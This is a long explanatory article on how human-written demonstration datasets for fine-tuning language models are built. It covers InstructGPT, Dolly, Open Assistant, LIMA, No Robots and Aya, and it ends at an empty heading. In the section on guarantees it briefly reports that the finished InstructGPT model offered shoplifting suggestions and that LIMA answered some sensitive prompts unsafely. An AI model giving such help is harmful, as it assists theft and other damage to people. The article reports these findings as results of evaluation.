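# Human-written demonstration datasets for aligning language models: how they are built and what they can guarantee

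## What a demonstration dataset is and what training on it does

A demonstration dataset is a collection of prompts, each paired with an answer that a person wrote or chose. Developers train a language model on these pairs so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used this as the first step in turning its earlier model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

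Training on demonstrations starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce writing, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model therefore continues a question as it would any other text. On the web, the text after a question is often an answer, but it can also be another question or a list of links, so the model may produce any of these.

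For example, in one prompt from the InstructGPT data, a labeller (a person paid to write, rate or rank answers) defined the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence that used it. The recorded answer is "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." The prompt and answer together make up one demonstration. Given the same prompt, GPT-3, the base model, wrote a new definition of the word and repeated the request, three times in all, as if it were extending a school worksheet. InstructGPT did answer the request, though wordily. It restated the definition and then wrote a sentence about a woman called Lori who moved to a city and stumbled on the right job.

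InstructGPT had further training after the demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. An exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) comes closer to isolating it. The reader trains a small base model on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples, and prints its responses to the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives short answers and then stops.

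Training on a demonstration dataset is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains a base model further to raise the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated answers.

### The training loss

For each demonstration the training program joins the prompt and the answer into one text and has the model compute, at every position in the answer, the probability of the token that the writer actually used. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the mean of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

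L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A token that the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable tokens add more. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch of demonstrations. The model never composes its own answer during this process, because at each position it is given the writer's earlier tokens and scored only on the probability it assigns to the writer's next one.

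Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the demonstrated answer is "It is Canberra", and each word is one token. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.2, then "Canberra" 0.8.

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Sum (before rounding) | | 2.526 |
| Mean | | 0.842 |

In this invented example, nearly two thirds of the loss comes from "is", which affects only the phrasing. "Canberra", the only word that determines whether the answer is true, contributes about 9 per cent.

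Suppose a second prompt asks for the capital of Turkey, and the writer answers "It is Istanbul", which is false. If the model also gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is again 0.842, and training raises the probability of "Istanbul" just as it raised that of "Canberra". A false answer can even have a lower loss than a true one. If the base model's training text contains the mistake so often that the model gives "Istanbul" a probability of 0.9, the loss drops to 0.803. The loss depends only on token probabilities, so any connection between training and truth must come from the people who wrote, chose or checked the answers.

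The model reads the prompt's tokens as context, but the program masks them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict what users ask. In conversations of several turns, Lambert notes, developers either count every reply by the assistant or mask all but the last. Masking prompts is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, varying the weights on prompt tokens and answer tokens between 0 and 1. The conventional setting never had the best average over their five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by a relative 6.55 per cent on average. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the best of 35 settings by its score on those same benchmarks, and some setting would have come out ahead by luck. In many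 cases, even training on the prompts alone made a model better at following instructions than its base model.

When the loss is averaged over all the answer tokens in the collection, as in the formula that Chatterjee and colleagues give, long answers count for more than short ones. For example, LIMA (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a carefully assembled set of 1,000 examples, takes 200 of its answers from the how-to site wikiHow. Going by the average lengths in the paper, this fifth of the examples contains more than half of the answer tokens.

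The other property is that a lower loss on answers the model has not seen does not reliably mean better answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after the first pass, the usual sign that a model is memorising its examples, but people's ratings of the outputs kept improving with more passes. Zhou and colleagues found the same with perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss (2.32 in the Canberra example). As perplexity on held-out answers rose, so did the quality of the model's own answers, as graded by ChatGPT. They chose the final version of the model by hand. The loss is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the answers are, which is a separate question from whether they are true.

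### Preference data and RLHF

Demonstrations are usually the first of several kinds of human data. For InstructGPT, labellers also ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. Such rankings are preference data, which are judgements of which of two or more answers is better. OpenAI used them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and then trained the SFT model further to produce answers that scored well. Fitting the reward model and training with its scores make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A demonstration gives the model one answer to imitate, token by token. Preference data, as Lambert points out, concern whole answers, and they also carry information about what to avoid. However, they provide no independent standard of truth, because the reward model is fitted to what labellers preferred.

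### The main human-written datasets

The best-known collections differ most in who wrote the answers. OpenAI paid contractors. Databricks, a software company, had its own staff write a dataset named Dolly. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that managers made the work a game to encourage people to take part. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, singled out the release because other recent models like it had been trained on text derived from GPT-3. Open Assistant, presented in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), relied on unpaid volunteers. LIMA took most of its answers from public websites.

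| Dataset | Year | Size | Who wrote the answers | Licence | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's SFT set | 2022 | 12,725 demonstrations for training, 1,653 for validation | Paid labellers, from a team of about 40 | Not released | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dolly | 2023 | About 15,000 demonstrations | Databricks employees, close to 5,000 of them | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Databricks |
| Open Assistant | 2023 | 161,443 messages, of which 69,614 in the assistant's role | Volunteers, from more than 13,500 who took part; models wrote 8,576 of all messages | "Fully permissive" | Kilcher and colleagues |
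| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 demonstrations | Users of Stack Exchange (400), wikiHow (200) and Reddit (150); the paper's authors (200); an existing collection of language tasks (50) | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| No Robots | 2023 | About 10,000 demonstrations | Human writers | – | Lambert |

The sizes are less comparable than they look. Open Assistant's figure counts messages, including those in the user's role and those in unfinished conversations. InstructGPT's count includes many similar examples, because OpenAI made several demonstrations from one instruction by varying the worked examples in the prompt. Its answers are also very short. Those to labeller-written prompts average 38 tokens, with a median of 18. Multiplying counts by average lengths gives roughly 620,000 answer tokens for the whole InstructGPT set, including its validation part, and roughly 685,000 for LIMA. The two models split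 text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but LIMA appears to contain at least as much demonstrated text as the InstructGPT set, which has fourteen times as many examples.

These collections don't represent how the largest models learn today. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, but that large sets of synthetic (model-written) answers now work best on most tasks. He makes an exception for narrow purposes such as chat, where small, focused sets can still do well.

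### Four kinds of guarantee

A developer who trains on demonstrations might want assurance that the model answers in the intended manner and that its answers are true, unbiased and safe. Manner covers the form of an answer, such as whether it addresses the request, keeps to the requested length and stops when it is complete. An answer is true if it matches the facts, and a summary is true if it matches the text it summarises. Bias includes both stereotyped treatment of groups of people and the less obvious case in which answers reflect the outlook of a narrow set of writers. An answer is safe if neither reading it nor acting on it does harm.

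A response can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. The answer "It is Istanbul" has the right manner and does no harm, but it is wrong. An accurate account of how to shoplift is unsafe. A history of a war can be correct in every sentence and still be biased by what it leaves out.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also found uneven effects across the four qualities when they compared the largest GPT-3 with the same model after SFT but before RLHF. The demonstrations plainly improved manner, as labellers preferred the SFT model's outputs to GPT-3's even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. The results on the other three were mixed.

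| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share of answers that are true | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| TruthfulQA, share both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs, entropy (higher counts as less biased) | 0.410 | 0.241 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity score | 0.231 | 0.211 |

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models. The share of true answers nearly doubled, but the share that were both true and informative hardly changed, so most of the gain came from true but uninformative answers. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype, and an unbiased model should assign equal probability to both. By that standard, the SFT model was more biased than GPT-3. A weakness of this measure is that it penalises any strong preference, including one for the sentence without the stereotype. Toxicity fell slightly,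 and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model's low scores from human raters may partly reflect very short or degenerate outputs.

Some of this comes from the answers themselves. One InstructGPT prompt contains a news report that weekly claims for unemployment benefit rose from 866,000 to 870,000. The labeller's summary is written exactly as the prompt asked, down to the punctuation of the bullet points, but it wrongly gives the first figure as 860,000. Databricks warns users of Dolly that the data may contain factual errors and reflect the biases of Wikipedia, and that it probably reflects the interests of Databricks employees. The company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded the last point to Tech Brew, saying that "whenever you have a sample, you have a sample bias."

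Safety can also conflict with the other aims, so someone has to decide which comes first. OpenAI told the labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the finished model offered suggestions.

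Even an error-free demonstration dataset does not guarantee how a model trained on it will behave. Its builders can check every answer, and training will make those answers more probable in reply to the same prompts. But the model's responses to other prompts depend on how it generalises, which the training loss does not measure. LIMA's training data included careful full or partial refusals for 13 objectionable prompts, and the trained model still responded unsafely to 6 of 30 sensitive test prompts.

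## Finding the prompts and hiring and instructing the writers

Demonstrations directly train a model only on the prompts in the dataset, so a developer first has to decide where to get them. Developers have drawn on real users of a model, paid labellers, public forums and existing collections of language tasks. Users' prompts reflect actual demand, but collecting them requires a running product and the users' permission. Labellers can invent prompts before any product exists, though they have to guess what users will ask. Forum posts, LIMA's largest source, come with answers, but people wrote those answers for other forum readers. Task collections are large and cheap, but they overrepresent tasks whose answers a program can score.

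### Whose requests the prompts resemble

Ouyang and colleagues compared their own data with FLAN and T0, two public collections that pair standard language tasks with written instructions. They trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's output to that of the SFT model, which was trained on 12,725 demonstrations, in 29.8 per cent of comparisons. They preferred the T0 model's output to the SFT model's in 26.8 per cent. The SFT model had an advantage because the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did some of its training prompts. But OpenAI was building the model for those customers, and the public collections covered their requests poorly. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public collections, made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while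 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, later built the No Robots dataset to the same proportions. The category counts on the dataset's card match the shares that OpenAI's labellers found among customer prompts in almost every category.

| Kind of request | Share of OpenAI customers' prompts | Examples in No Robots |
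|---|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story | 45.6% | 4,560 |
| Open question, with no text supplied | 12.4% | 1,240 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 1,120 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 850 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 660 |
| Summarising | 4.2% | 420 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 350 |
| Other | 3.5% | – |
| Coding | – | 350 |
| Closed question, about a supplied text | 2.6% | 260 |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 190 |

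Hugging Face's mix differs from OpenAI's only in having ten extra chat examples and a coding category in place of "other". Copying the mix gave Hugging Face a realistic spread of tasks without needing customers of its own. It also tied the dataset to what people asked of OpenAI's early models, and users tend to ask for what a model can already do. For instance, GPT-3's users rarely gave it plain instructions.

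### How OpenAI gathered the InstructGPT prompts

That habit left OpenAI with little to start from, because it needed prompts written as instructions in order to train a model to follow them. It therefore asked labellers to write three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** any task the labeller could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction together with several worked examples. For the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet", the examples would be tweets, each marked "Positive" or "Negative".
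- **User-based:** tasks modelled on the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeller first reduced the applications to vague descriptions of tasks.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. The company could then collect instructions from customers who tried the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed them a notice that it might train later models on their prompts. It left out prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get. It also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, took no more than about 200 from any organisation, and filtered personal information out of the training data.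 No organisation's prompts were split between the training and validation data.

Customers, though, supplied only 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts in the demonstration data, or 11 per cent. Contractors working as labellers invented the other 11,295. Customers supplied most of the training prompts in the preference data, with 26,584 to the labellers' 6,623.

Many of those 11,295 prompts also shared an instruction. OpenAI could make K demonstrations from a few-shot instruction with K worked examples. With five tweets labelled by sentiment, for example, the first demonstration would show tweets 2 to 5 with their labels and require the model to label tweet 1. The second would leave tweet 2 for the model to label, and so on. All five demonstrations would contain the same instruction and tweets, and would differ mainly in which label the model had to produce. The prompt lengths are consistent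 with this, with a median of 324 tokens for the labellers' prompts and 67 for the customers'.

The demonstrations are therefore not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the labellers' prompts came from few-shot instructions with ten worked examples each. The 11,295 demonstrations would then contain about 6,200 separate instructions. A labeller who misunderstood one few-shot instruction would have repeated the mistake in ten demonstrations.

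Gaps in the prompts also matter. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the finished InstructGPT model offered several theories and never rejected the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to handle them. Labellers also marked only 0.9 per cent of the demonstration prompts in the training set as having sensitive content, compared with 6.9 per cent in the preference data. If that share holds for the whole training set, only about 115 demonstrations dealt with sensitive subjects.

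### Screening the writers

Sensitive content was nevertheless the main concern when OpenAI chose its labellers. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test, which OpenAI judged on four criteria:

1. **Agreement on sensitive speech.** The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. They then measured how often a candidate's marks agreed with theirs.
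2. **Agreement on rankings.** Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. **Writing answers to sensitive prompts.** Candidates answered a small set of prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings into a "demonstration score".
4. **Self-assessed range.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these replies to assemble a team that covered a broad range between its members.

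The cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement on the first two criteria and a demonstration score of 6 out of 7. Ouyang and colleagues call them soft because the final choice, which the researchers made from anonymised results, was subjective.

The first three criteria all measured candidates by the standards of OpenAI's researchers, so the test favoured people who judged and wrote as the researchers wanted. Only the third required candidates to write an answer, and it tested tact more than knowledge. A candidate who ranked false answers highly might have lost marks on the second, but no criterion directly measured whether a candidate could check a claim or answer a question on an unfamiliar subject correctly.

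OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the screened labellers did, so the model's appeal evidently didn't depend on who had passed the screening. The comparison doesn't show whether unscreened people would have written equally good demonstrations, because the second group produced no training data.

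Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with labellers who worked full-time. They trained the labellers at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions during the project when labellers found them confusing or the researchers changed their minds about what to measure, so the demonstrations were not all written to the same instructions.

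### Changing the order of priorities

For each prompt, labellers had to work out what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. They also had to consider whether an answer was true and whether it might do harm. When these aims conflicted, they put helpfulness first, but OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluation.

The guidelines printed in the paper are those for the evaluation. They define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. For example, if a user asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the output should reject the premise, and a reply that the reasons are unclear would count as misleading. Labellers should normally rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They can rate the more helpful output higher if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not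 about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or lending. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAI used a different order in training because putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Applications carry different risks, so each would probably need its own limits on what the model refuses. The model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. Ouyang and colleagues left these decisions to later work, but conceded that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

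For most prompts, such as a request for a story about a frog, the order of priorities makes no difference. It matters when a user asks for something like a persuasive leaflet claiming that a safe vaccine causes infertility. A labeller following the training instructions could justify writing it, but an evaluator following the later instructions would mark it down. If a model does badly on such a prompt, we can't tell from the evaluation alone whether it failed to learn from its demonstrations or learned from them as intended. Anyone who reuses the demonstrations also inherits the old priorities, because the prompts and answers don't record which rule the labeller followed.

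Helpfulness probably seldom conflicted with avoiding harm in the InstructGPT demonstrations, because few of the prompts were sensitive. It may have conflicted with truthfulness more often, because that can happen on any factual subject. For example, a labeller who is unsure of a date can leave it out or guess, and the guess looks more helpful.

### Company employees and professional annotators

Databricks had its own employees write demonstrations because of a licensing problem. The first Dolly model was trained on a dataset that a Stanford team built with OpenAI's service, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to train competing models. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that users most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that they could not. Answers written by employees were not subject to OpenAI's restriction.

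Databricks ran a contest for its staff in March and April 2023. According to KDnuggets' *Dolly 2.0* (2023), it promised a big award to the top 20 contributors. The company asked for prompts and answers in eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper and one left open. For some categories, employees could copy reference passages from Wikipedia, but they were not to use any other website or a generative model. From halfway through the contest, they could also answer colleagues' questions, but they had to rephrase each question and pick only ones they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly.

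Under this last rule, writers had to judge their own knowledge, which OpenAI's screening had not directly measured. Otherwise, Databricks put volume ahead of control. It kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the tasks, and it warns users that the answers may therefore not follow a strict standard. Tech Brew reports that the contest encouraged employees to improve one another's entries, but Databricks later had to delete entries whose answer merely repeated the instruction, which a careful reading of every entry should have caught.

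The main argument for using employees is that they are quick to recruit and know their own field. In a statement quoted by Blocks and Files, Databricks described its data as "generated by professionals" and contrasted it with synthetic sets. But these professionals worked at a technology company, and Ghodsi told Tech Brew that they included very few doctors or musicians. An employee who answered a medical question for Dolly was therefore usually not a medical expert.

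For No Robots, Hugging Face used "skilled human annotators", according to the dataset card. The set contains 9,500 training and 500 test examples, all in English and mostly with a single request and answer. Paid annotators can spend more time on an answer than employees who have another job to do, and they can attempt prompts that require sustained control of style. In one example, the writer plays a chatbot that stutters and acts unsure of itself while answering three factual questions. It says that the founder of Coca-Cola "might be John Pemberton". The hesitation is part of the role and doesn't reflect doubt about the fact, so the demonstration teaches a manner of speaking while also conveying a correct name.

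The No Robots card leaves the fields for the annotation process and the annotators' identity blank, so users have to trust that the annotators were skilled. Databricks at least documents the loose instructions it gave Dolly's writers. No Robots is also limited to non-commercial use, unlike Dolly.

### Fluent speakers of 65 languages

Unlike these three projects, the one described in *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) was designed to collect answers in many languages. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, led the volunteer project. Translated English demonstrations are easier to produce but can introduce their own biases and often miss the cultural context, so the project invited anyone fluent in a language to contribute, with or without knowledge of AI. 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and the dataset contains 204,114 prompts with answers in 65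 languages.

Because there was no entrance test, the organisers relied on checking work after it was written. Contributors could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing pair or rate other people's work. Newcomers could also learn the format by editing, so the organisers loaded about a million machine-translated pairs onto the platform. A new pair earned two points and an edit up to three, and a public leaderboard showed the totals.

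Midway through the project, the organisers added the Aya Score, which measured quality as well as quantity, using ratings from other contributors in the same language. In an accompanying guideline, they urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The number of contributions and the length of the answers then rose markedly. Reviewers were somewhat more likely to approve longer examples (the correlation between length and approval was 0.27). The incentive clearly changed the form of the answers, but length is only weak evidence that an answer is good and no evidence that it is true.

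Peer review depends on having enough contributors in each language. The median language had 15. In 12 languages the five most active people supplied everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did all the writing and editing. One contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic. In these, the prompt was an extract from a text and the answer was its continuation. Without an instruction to continue the text, such examples demonstrate simple text continuation, the base-model behaviour that SFT is supposed to change.

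The size of the Aya dataset, like that of InstructGPT's, should be interpreted with caution. It consists of 138,844 original pairs and 65,270 edited ones, and 43,641 of the edits revise Aya's own originals. Singh and colleagues included all the originals and any edit that changed at least five characters. The dataset can therefore contain both an answer that a contributor judged inadequate and its correction, and training on the whole set raises the probability of both.

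### Recruiting experts in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have since turned to people with professional qualifications, whom they usually reach through intermediaries. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes one of the largest, Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 and valued at $10 billion. Mercor pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths. According to company figures reported by Fortune (2026), it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 per cent of them in the United States. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Handshake, a former job site for graduates, earns nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from such work, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

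The $1,000 an hour in the first headline is far from typical. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* gives an average of $31 an hour for freelance AI trainers in early 2026, though this figure calls for some caution because Mercor is trying to recruit them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert questions. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. One question required comparing methods for studying variants in regulatory DNA and recommending how to test thousands of them for under $50,000. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost around $200. At that rate, a set the size of No Robots would cost about $2 million in pay alone.

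Writing full answers is only part of the work. According to Fortune, Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) to grade how well a model drafts a legal brief or a financial memo. The lawyers and doctors in Hornstein and Weinberg's report also grade model answers. Because much of this expert labour is grading, the large number of people hired is a poor guide to how many demonstrations they write.

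Recruiters now test applicants' subject knowledge, which OpenAI's earlier test largely left out. At Mercor, an AI system gives applicants an interview tailored to their field, and staff review the result. The company also typically verifies licence numbers, degree records or professional certificates, according to its *How To Earn Money Training AI Models Remotely (2026)*. These checks can exclude people with no training in the subject, but they cannot establish that a particular answer is right. For the question about regulatory DNA, only other specialists could check the answer, at a similar hourly rate.

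## Collecting conversations from volunteers in the Open Assistant project

Open Assistant's contributors were unpaid, unlike Mercor's specialists, who earn an hourly wage. According to The Decoder, Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann founded the project. LAION, the non-profit that hosted it, describes the aim as an open-source assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

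The organisers couldn't count on a volunteer staying for a whole conversation, so they built a website that split the work into single tasks. A contributor could write a first prompt, reply as the assistant or the user, label a message, or rank several assistant replies. Contributors either chose a kind of task or let the site assign one based on which tasks were most needed. If someone left after writing one reply, other people could continue the conversation.

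### Growing a conversation tree

The site stored each conversation as a tree, which starts with a prompt and branches wherever a message has more than one reply. *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, OpenAssistant's description of the project's later data, shows part of a tree that begins "Why can't we divide by 0?". Two assistant replies explain the rule in different words. Under one, someone in the user's role complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and another assistant reply explains what those are. Any path from the first prompt to a later message is a thread, which reads like an ordinary conversation.

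A first prompt had to be chosen by lottery and pass a review before anyone could answer it. Contributors liked writing first prompts so much that the site would otherwise have had far more than anyone could answer, so the lottery selected only a fixed number to continue at any time. Three contributors also checked each prompt for spam and breaches of the guidelines, and it needed a score of at least 0.6 to pass. If every review counts equally for or against, a prompt needed at least two favourable reviews out of three. If it failed, its tree ended immediately.

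A tree that passed entered its growing state, in which contributors wrote replies that alternated between the assistant's and the user's roles. Three people reviewed each new reply, marking problems such as hate speech, personal information or the wrong language, and rating qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. Contributors also ranked the assistant replies to the same message. Once a tree had all its messages, reviews and rankings, it was complete, and the project could release it for training.

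Kilcher and colleagues published the settings that controlled this process:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviews of each first prompt and each reply | 3 |
| Score needed for acceptance | 0.6 |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5 |
| Maximum replies to one message | 2 |
| User replies to each assistant message | 1 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Rankings required | 3 |

The organisers varied the settings during data collection, so these values don't describe every tree. Another setting stopped the site from asking for new prompts in any language that already had 1,000 waiting in the lottery. With 35 languages, that would allow about 35,000 waiting prompts, but the first release contains 52,159, so the limit must have been higher or absent at some point.

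A tree that branches as much as the settings allow has nine messages in its first four levels: one first prompt, two answers, one user reply to each answer, and two answers to each reply. Contributors have to write the nine messages, review each one three times, and rank each of the three pairs of answers three times, which makes 45 tasks for six answers. Because all this work depends on the first prompt, Kilcher and colleagues thought its review deserved special attention.

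Each of the six answers can serve as a demonstration, with the conversation before it as the prompt. But all six come from the same opening question, so one tree offers less variety than six separate questions would.

### Writing as the assistant

The guidelines told contributors to be polite and friendly, to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and to give only information that credible sources had verified, or else tell the user it was unverified. On risky subjects such as medicine, law and chemistry, they had to warn of the dangers and explain that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong. When a user asked for the assistant's opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any.

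A chemist who volunteered for the project therefore had to write as if she were a program that could make mistakes, even when she understood the question perfectly. Contributors also had to leave out facts the assistant could not access, such as the current weather. A model would learn to imitate their replies, so a warning about the limits of language models would be true when the model repeated it, even though it was untrue of the person who wrote it.

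OpenAI's labellers had put helpfulness first, whereas Open Assistant's guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness together at the top of the list. That ordering doesn't settle conflicts between the two, but the guidelines do cover the common case of a writer who doesn't know the answer. Contributors had to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct reply and above an incorrect one.

Contributors who wrote prompts were supposed to ask about real situations, vary their phrasing and politeness, and include questions without a clear answer. They were not supposed to make requests that the assistant could only refuse. Contributors who wrote the assistant's replies could still refuse illegal or highly inappropriate requests, but the organisers preferred that they give useful warnings rather than refuse whole categories of request. If contributors followed the rule for prompts, the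 trees contain few requests that call for a flat refusal, so a model trained on them has few refusals to learn from.

The project gave contributors conflicting cues about length. Its guidelines told them to keep replies concise and not to overload the user, and the project told people ranking replies not to judge them by length. But the box where contributors typed their replies had a progress bar beneath it, which Kilcher and colleagues say they added to encourage longer messages. The bar may have been a sensible way to prevent one-line answers, but contributors saw it every time they wrote a reply, while the advice to be concise was one item in a long list. Any padding the bar encouraged could also count for more in the training loss.

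### Points, moderators and pasted answers

The site gave contributors points, which moved them up through levels and onto daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. An assistant reply earned more points than a first prompt because it took more work. Many of those points came later, if reviewers accepted the reply and rankers placed it high, and the reply could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down.

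Moderators also had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Because contributors far outnumbered moderators, the moderators used this list to decide whose messages to examine first. They could delete a single message or everything a person had written. The site automatically deleted any reply that collected more than four red flags, and stopped a tree when more than 25 people had skipped replying to one of its messages.

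To see what moderation removed, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages. The deleted messages had an average toxicity of 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for the retained ones. The low average among the deleted messages suggests that people removed most of them for reasons other than toxicity. These could include factual errors, poor grammar, or a reply's position beneath a message that moderators had deleted.

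Pasted answers from ChatGPT were harder to deal with. The guidelines forbade contributors to copy text from any source without editing it, and mentioned ChatGPT by name. The organisers banned people who pasted its answers, and they used text searches to look for more. These searches could miss an answer if the contributor had cut or reworded the telltale phrases. The points system also gave people a reason to cheat, since a fluent answer that took seconds to paste could earn as many points as one that took half an hour to research. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some contributors may have used automated tools despite these efforts.

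The project also openly included 8,576 synthetic messages. Each message has a field recording whether a model wrote it, and OpenAssistant's sample entry names an early Open Assistant model as the author of a story that three people reviewed. Anyone who wants only human writing can filter these messages out. Pasted answers that the searches missed have no such mark, so the description "human-written" depends partly on the volunteers' honesty.

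### Merging the rankings

Contributors often disagreed about which reply was best, so the project combined their rankings into one using ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised in the 1980s. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts the results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

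Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B.

| Comparison | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Accept |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Accept |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Drop, because it closes a cycle |

The majorities form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so no order can satisfy all three. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority and keeps the other two, which gives the order A, B, C. Reply A comes first even though five of the nine people preferred C. Any other order would have gone against a larger majority.

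Under the published settings, however, each message could have at most two replies, so there was at most one comparison to make, and ranked pairs reduced to a majority vote. When three rankers each choose one reply, the winner gets either two votes or three. The merged ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether the choice was unanimous.

Messages with three or more replies, which other settings would have allowed, do need such a method. But three rankers are too few for it to resolve a cycle among three replies. If one ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so no majority is the weakest.

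In every cycle that three rankers can produce over three replies, each pairwise majority is two to one. If all three put A above B, a cycle would also require two of them to put B above C and two to put C above A. At least one person would have to do both, and would therefore put B above A, which contradicts the unanimous vote. The three majorities are therefore always exactly tied, and the final order depends on how the program breaks the tie. Such ties need not be frequent. If three people ranked three replies at random, a cycle would appear once in 18 times on average.

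A merged ranking is also only relative, so if all the replies to a question are false, one of them still comes first. The ranking page therefore let contributors mark all the replies as factually incorrect.

### What the volunteers produced

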